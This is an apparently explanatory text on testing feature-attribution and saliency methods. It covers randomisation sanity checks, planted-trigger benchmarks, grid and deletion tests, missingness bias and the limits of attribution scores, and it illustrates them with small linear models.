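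Large activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the probability that the second group contributes more to the neuron's positive output is at most about 3%. Even a correct map should therefore keep some of its structure.

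Randomising the layers nearest the pixels first avoids much of this problem. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with the usual one on two ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomisation began at the pixels. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, changed noticeably.

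Another objection concerns the similarity measures. For two patches with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c,

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + k₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + k₁)] × [(2c + k₂) / (v₁ + v₂ + k₂)]

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, c is about zero and so is the second fraction. The test then treats the maps as completely changed, which counts as the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. Because gradients in deep networks resemble noise, part of their good performance may come from the noise and not from sensitivity to the weights.

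Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but better on a deletion test that blurred the highest-scoring regions. The deletion result is only partial evidence that guided backpropagation's maps reflect what the model learned, because classifiers often rely on objects, and a map that outlines objects whatever the weights are could also do well on that test.

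The choice of images can also affect whether trained and untrained networks produce different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing worth highlighting except the digit. Both networks may respond to the digit, so a good method could return similar maps for both.

Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network and an untrained one should produce different maps. In one task, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to identify the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect learning in some tasks, but this doesn't show that it will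 in others.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the cascading test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be useless for a particular task.

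### A test based on entropy

Hedström and colleagues propose a version that avoids direct comparisons between maps. They randomise the whole network and calculate the relative rise in histogram entropy, the entropy of how often each score value occurs:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

They use 100 bins. They expect a faithful method to have a positive score, because an untrained network has less certain output and should produce a more disordered map than a trained one.

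This changed the ranking of methods considerably. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but some real methods occasionally ranked even lower. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and images.

Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable the tests were by making small and large changes to the model or input. Over 16 comparisons, the entropy-based test averaged 0.65 and the original test 0.61, where 1 is ideal. The entropy-based test scored higher in 12 of the 16, though often by a small margin. A third version, which keeps SSIM but first smooths the maps as SmoothGrad does, scored 0.62.

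The new test can miss a large change because histogram entropy ignores position. If randomisation changed a map from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0, 0), the score would be 0.

### How even maps and noise fare

Randomising the weights can distinguish two methods that give the same even map. For Model B, both integrated gradients and equal division give (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). If random weights of 0.5, −1.1, 0.2 and 0.9 replace the learned ones, integrated gradients gives (0.5, −1.1, 0.2, 0.9), while equal division gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). Integrated gradients passes the test because its map was even only while the weights were equal. The equal-division map is still even and only its total has changed, so that method fails.

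The numerical scores work less well in this case. The next table gives them for four comparison maps made without looking inside the model. The SSIM values assume that the software first rescales each map to the same overall size, as Binder and colleagues recommend.

| Comparison map | SSIM | Rank correlation | Entropy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, with the same sign before and after | 1 | Undefined | 0/0 |
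| Blank | Undefined | Undefined | 0/0 |
| Edge detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New random noise each time | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

For the even map, all variances and covariances are zero, so the second fraction in SSIM is k₂/k₂, or 1. The means are equal after rescaling, so the first fraction is also 1. SSIM is therefore 1, and the map fails the test. But if the random weights make the total negative, every score changes sign and SSIM falls to about −1, even though each score's share of the total is unchanged.

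Rank correlation is undefined because all the scores tie. If the software breaks ties by position, both maps get the same order and the correlation is 1. The entropy-based score is 0/0 because a single bin holds all the scores in both maps. It is also undefined for integrated gradients on Model B, even though the method responded correctly to the new weights, because the score measures a relative rise in entropy and the entropy starts at zero.

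A nearly even map can appear unchanged or completely changed after randomisation, depending on the similarity measure. Suppose randomisation turns (0.765, 0.755, 0.745, 0.735) into (0.735, 0.745, 0.755, 0.765). No score changes by more than about 4%, but the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible. Cosine similarity, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues used for text, is 0.9996, close to the maximum of 1.

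A milder version of this disagreement occurs in real maps. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) converted medical image classifiers to a lower numerical precision and compared 3,600 pairs of maps whose scores are positive and add up to 1. The average cosine similarity was 0.99996, but the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by 96.9% on average.

A method that outputs pure noise ignores the model, yet it passes the original test with an almost perfect result if the software draws new random numbers for each map. It fails if the software reuses the same random seed, because the two maps are then identical.

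## Testing whether an even map describes the model

If replacing a model's learned weights with random ones changes a method's maps, the method depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe the model wrongly. A developer who gets an even map can first check whether the method outperforms maps made without the model and whether it finds features known to matter. The developer can then remove parts of the input and see how the model responds.

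### Comparison with a blank map

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer when a small picture, called a trigger, appeared on a photograph. A smiley face, for example, made it answer "bullfrog". The triggers worked on at least 85% of photographs, so an attribution map for the wrong answer should highlight them.

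Sixteen attribution methods were tested on 100 photographs containing the trigger. Each map had scores between −1 and 1, and the target map had a 1 for every pixel of the trigger and a 0 everywhere else. A map's error was its average absolute difference per pixel from the target. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but nearly all of them almost always did worse than a blank map. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

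The measure favours blank maps because the target is small. The trigger is 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or 8.2% of the area. A blank map is wrong only on those pixels, so its distance from the target is 0.082. An even map in which every pixel scores c, with c between 0 and 1, has a distance of

0.082 + 0.837c

A blank map is therefore closer to the target than any even map with positive scores.

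A map with structure can easily do worse than a blank one too. If no score is negative, each unit of score on the trigger reduces the total distance by one, and each unit elsewhere increases it by one. The map therefore does better than a blank one only if the trigger receives more than half of the total score. Suppose a method gives each trigger pixel ten times as much as any other pixel. The trigger would be obvious on a heatmap, but the map would still do worse than a blank one because the trigger would have only 47% of the total score.

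Casper and colleagues conceded that a map can inform a person even if it doesn't highlight exactly the trigger. They also pointed out that a blank map is easy to beat, because a map that highlighted a single trigger pixel and nothing else would do better. The test is hard mainly for methods that assign a little importance to the whole image.

The target may also be wrong for two of the four triggers, which worked only on photographs of one class, such as wallets. The network had to use the rest of the photograph to recognise the wallet, so a correct map would give some importance to pixels outside the trigger.

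A later version of the paper uses correlation instead of distance, which removes the advantage of a blank map. A blank or even map has no defined correlation with the target, because its scores do not vary. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values were only modestly better on average.

A developer with an even map will find the trigger's share easier to interpret than either measure. An even map gives the trigger 8.2% of the importance, so a method has located the trigger only if it assigns a clearly higher share.

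### Planted features

Zhou, Booth and colleagues used shares in this way in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They took photographs of two similar bird species and relabelled them at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network with high accuracy on these photographs must rely on the alteration, so the altered area should receive nearly all the importance, whatever its size.

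Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was the best of the five attribution methods. On average, it gave 69% of the importance to altered areas that covered 40% of the image. An even map would have given them 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between an even map and a correct one.

Attribution methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A network can recognise a label by the missing watermark, and a correct map would then highlight the place where the watermark would have been. A map that shows nothing there could mislead a developer about why the network chose that label.

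Zhou and colleagues also calculated maps at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too. This happened consistently only for SHAP when the alteration was a watermark.

Researchers tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. They made up 7.9% of the text, so uniform attention would have given them 7.9% of the total. They received 8.6% in one training run and an average of 10.3% over eleven runs.

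The attention weights varied from word to word but did not single out the words that mattered. A map can therefore give those words about the same share of importance as an even map would, without being even itself. The weights may have missed those words partly because information mixes between positions, but they were still a poor guide to which words mattered.

Missing data can provide a known answer without any planting, because data that nobody observed should receive no credit. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied models that use six kinds of data, including brain scans and spinal-fluid tests, to predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid up to four kinds of data and filled the gaps in five different ways. On average, the hidden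 data received between 12% and 23% of the total credit, depending on how the gaps were filled.

When four of the six kinds of input were missing, the maps gave them 28% to 45% of the importance. An even map would have given them 67%, so the maps were wrong but not even. This test is less clear-cut than one with a planted feature, because a filled-in value is still an input and can change the output. The results also depended on the reference input.

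### Disconnected parts of an image

A stricter test prevents most of the image from affecting the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and used each method to explain the class of one of them. The score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. A perfect map scores 1, and an even map scores ¼ because the correct cell is one of four.

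In the ordinary version, the network processes the whole grid. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did poorly at the pixel level, with positive scores nearly as common outside the correct cell as inside it. The positive scores outside the cell may not be errors, because two dogs of different breeds may share features, and the network could use one dog as evidence for the other's class.

In the DiFull version of the test, the network processes each of the four photographs in the grid separately and has a separate output for each one. The other three photographs cannot affect that output, so any credit they receive is wrong. Gradients and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM did worse when two photographs contained the same class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and therefore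 highlighted both.

RISE, the random-masking method, did poorly in both versions. On DiFull it located the correct cell well in only about half of the images. RISE credits pixels in a disconnected cell whenever a mask keeps them together with pixels that matter.

Model A, f(x) = 3·x₁, works like a small version of this test, with one connected feature and three disconnected ones. Integrated gradients scores 1, equal division scores 0.25, and RISE's map of (3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) scores 0.4.

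Comparing the two versions helps interpret an even map. If a method scores near ¼ on the ordinary grid but near 1 on DiFull, it can leave out features that have no effect, so the spread on the ordinary grid needs another explanation. If it also scores near ¼ on DiFull, the method is at fault. However, Rao and colleagues note that the test does not evaluate attributions within the correct cell. A method that spread importance evenly over that cell would score perfectly even if the network used only a few of its pixels.

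Some speckled maps contained a clear region. On one network, integrated gradients maps located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did once they were blurred over a window 257 pixels wide. Positive scores clustered in the correct cell and negative ones outside it. A developer should therefore blur the signed scores before concluding that a speckled map has no clear region, because taking absolute values first could hide the pattern.

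A longer version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found similar results on deeper networks. It also explains that disconnecting a cell is more reliable than painting it black, because a network can still respond to the shape and position of a black patch, while a disconnected cell cannot influence the output.

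### Removing features from the real model

Planted features and grids test a method on specially made models or inputs, while the deletion test checks the method's map of the real model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and replaces them with the average colour. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed, up to 90%. A large area means that the low-ranked pixels mattered little.

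An even map doesn't rank the parts of the input, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them by position, it might remove an image's pixels from top to bottom, and the score would depend on where the object was. Random tie-breaking avoids this, but the average over many random orders can be misleading.

Suppose a developer removes the four features of Models A and B one at a time. For Model B, f(x) = 0.75·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the output falls from 3 to 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0, whatever the order. For Model A, the output stays at 3 until x₁ is removed and is 0 from then on. Averaged over all orders, Model A's outputs are the same as Model B's, so the developer has to look at the curves for individual orders to tell the models apart.

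If removing the features in any order gives the same curve, the output depends only on how many features remain, so the features are interchangeable and their Shapley values must be equal. The shape of the curve would also distinguish between the average, parity, maximum and product of three features, which all have the same Shapley values.

For images, the developer should remove whole blocks in random order. Removing random single pixels would thin out every region at about the same rate, so the curves could look alike even if the classifier used only one corner of the image.

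### Retraining after each removal

An image with most of its pixels missing looks very different from the images a classifier learned from. The classifier's output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%.

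The remove-and-retrain test ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, removes a given fraction of them, starting with the highest ranked, and trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images. The faster accuracy falls as the fraction grows, the better the ranking. On three collections of photographs, rankings by plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random ones.

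An even map with ties broken at random gives a random ranking, so by this test the three methods did no better than an even map. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other measures how much the scores vary between copies.

This result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that the test measures which features matter for accuracy, not which matter for a particular prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only x₁. If a model retrained without x₁ can do equally well with x₂, accuracy does not fall, and the test wrongly rejects a map that correctly highlighted x₁.

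An experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate their test shows the same difference. They made data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and removed the other twelve first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to remove the informative features. They concluded that retraining gives the right answer. However, all 16 features also shared a source of noise, so the original model could use the twelve uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. It may well have depended on those twelve, even though a new model could do without them.

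Speckled maps are at a particular disadvantage because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that still show roughly what was there, and a new network can learn to use them. Removing a whole patch destroys more information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when pixels were selected for removal using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and blurring the maps of another method brought it level with the best, so a good score may partly reflect smoothness.

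Satisfying completeness does not ensure that a method does well on this test either. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients satisfies completeness but did poorly.

### Bias from the removal itself

Retraining changes the model, but removing parts of the input without retraining can distort its output. Researchers call this missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumour". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

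They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removals. If p is a class's original frequency and q its frequency after removal, the bias is

sum over classes of q ln(q/p)

The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change how often the model gives each label. If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

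Missingness bias can make a map more even. Suppose blacking out any feature of Model A lowers the output by an extra 0.5, only because the model never saw black squares in training. Removing one feature at a time then gives (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and x₁ has 70% of the total. With 50 features, its share would be only 12.5%. The map would correctly describe how the model responds to black squares, but it would not describe what the model relies on in complete images.

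Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's raw class scores by one table of numbers and adds another, both chosen so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete ones. On medical images, text and tabular data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the model's architecture. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP also ranked features more accurately with the corrected model.

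The new maps describe the corrected model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the original one. The correction also trains the model to give its original answer even when the mask happens to cover the tumour, so it could hide some real dependence on the tumour. A simpler check is to repeat the test with different replacements, such as black, the average colour and a blur. If the map is even with only one of them, that replacement is probably the cause.

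### Controls and larger samples

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. Researchers train models that must use known features, then check that the planned method highlights those features. For an even map, useful controls are a model that adds up all its inputs with equal weight, like Model B, and one that uses a single region, like Model A.

An attribution method can be tested on two models, one known to use its whole input evenly and one known to rely on a small part of it. If the method returns an even map for both, as equal division does, it gives no evidence about the real model. If it returns a concentrated map for both, as a linear fit limited to one feature does, it imposes its own structure. The method distinguishes the two models only if it returns an even map for the first and a concentrated map for the second.

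At least one control should also have the same architecture as the real model and go through the same kind of training. Plain gradients pass on Models A and B because both are linear, but they can fail in a deep network because of saturation or abrupt jumps.

Methods that use random samples should also be checked with more samples. With too few, noise gives importance to every feature, and the map may look even. Suppose a method keeps each feature with probability one half and scores it by the average output with the feature minus the average without it. Suppose also that Models A and B are extended to 50 features, where A still uses only the first and B gives each a weight of 0.06. The table shows the approximate Gini index, which is 0 for an even map.

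| Number of random masks | Model A with 50 features | Model B with 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

With 100 masks, both maps are speckled, and x₁ has only about 20% of the total in Model A. With 10,000 masks, the noise is a tenth as large, x₁'s share rises to about 72%, and Model B's map becomes more even. If a map stays even as the number of masks grows, sampling noise is not the cause, but the method still may be. RISE's constant offset, for example, does not shrink with more masks.

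### What the scores cannot reveal

Even a correct map from a reliable method may not answer the developer's question. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns questions about how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its actual value. For example, would a higher income raise an applicant's score? The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
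- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference input lies outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways under consideration within that range and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between the two behaviours. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and specificity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

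sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves exactly 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result.

The proof relies on the model's freedom to bend between the reference input and the range in question. Compare Model B with

f(x) = 0.75·[min(3x₁, 2 − x₁) + … + min(3x₄, 2 − x₄)]

Each term in the brackets is 0 when its feature is 0 and 1 when its feature is 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) for both models, and setting x₁ to 0 lowers both outputs by 0.75. But raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises Model B's output by 0.075 and lowers the other model's output by the same amount. The even map correctly describes the contributions relative to zero, but it does not show whether a small increase in x₁ would raise or lower the output.

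The theorem does not apply to a model that the reader knows is linear, or to plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

Their guarantee concerns the worst-case model, so real networks could be easier to interpret. They tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

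### Querying the model directly

A developer with a specific question can often answer it by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that draws n random values of one feature within a distance δ of its actual value, and reports an effect if the output ever changes by more than a threshold. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the procedure never reports an effect that does not exist. It detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

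1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. Testing all combinations of values in a whole image this way would be impossible, so the developer has to choose a narrower question, such as whether blacking out the watermark changes the model's answer. That test takes one extra run but is open to missingness bias.

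The table applies the tests to an even map, (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), of each small model.

| Test | Model A | Model B | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare x₁'s share with the known answer | 25% instead of 100% | 25%, as it should be | A share no higher than an even map's counts against the method only if the correct share is higher |
| Remove features in several orders | Output falls from 3 to 0 in one step, at a point that depends on the order | Output falls by 0.75 at every step in any order | Different curves are evidence against an even map; identical curves in every order support it |
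| Run the method on both models as controls | Equal division: even. Integrated gradients: (3, 0, 0, 0) | Both methods: even | An even map is evidence about a model only if the method can also return a concentrated one |
| Use more random masks, with 50 features | Map sharpens | Map becomes more even | Sharpening means that noise had spread the importance |
| Set x₁ to 0 | Output falls from 3 to 0 | Output falls from 3 to 2.25 | A fall of 0.75 agrees with the map; a fall of 3 contradicts it |
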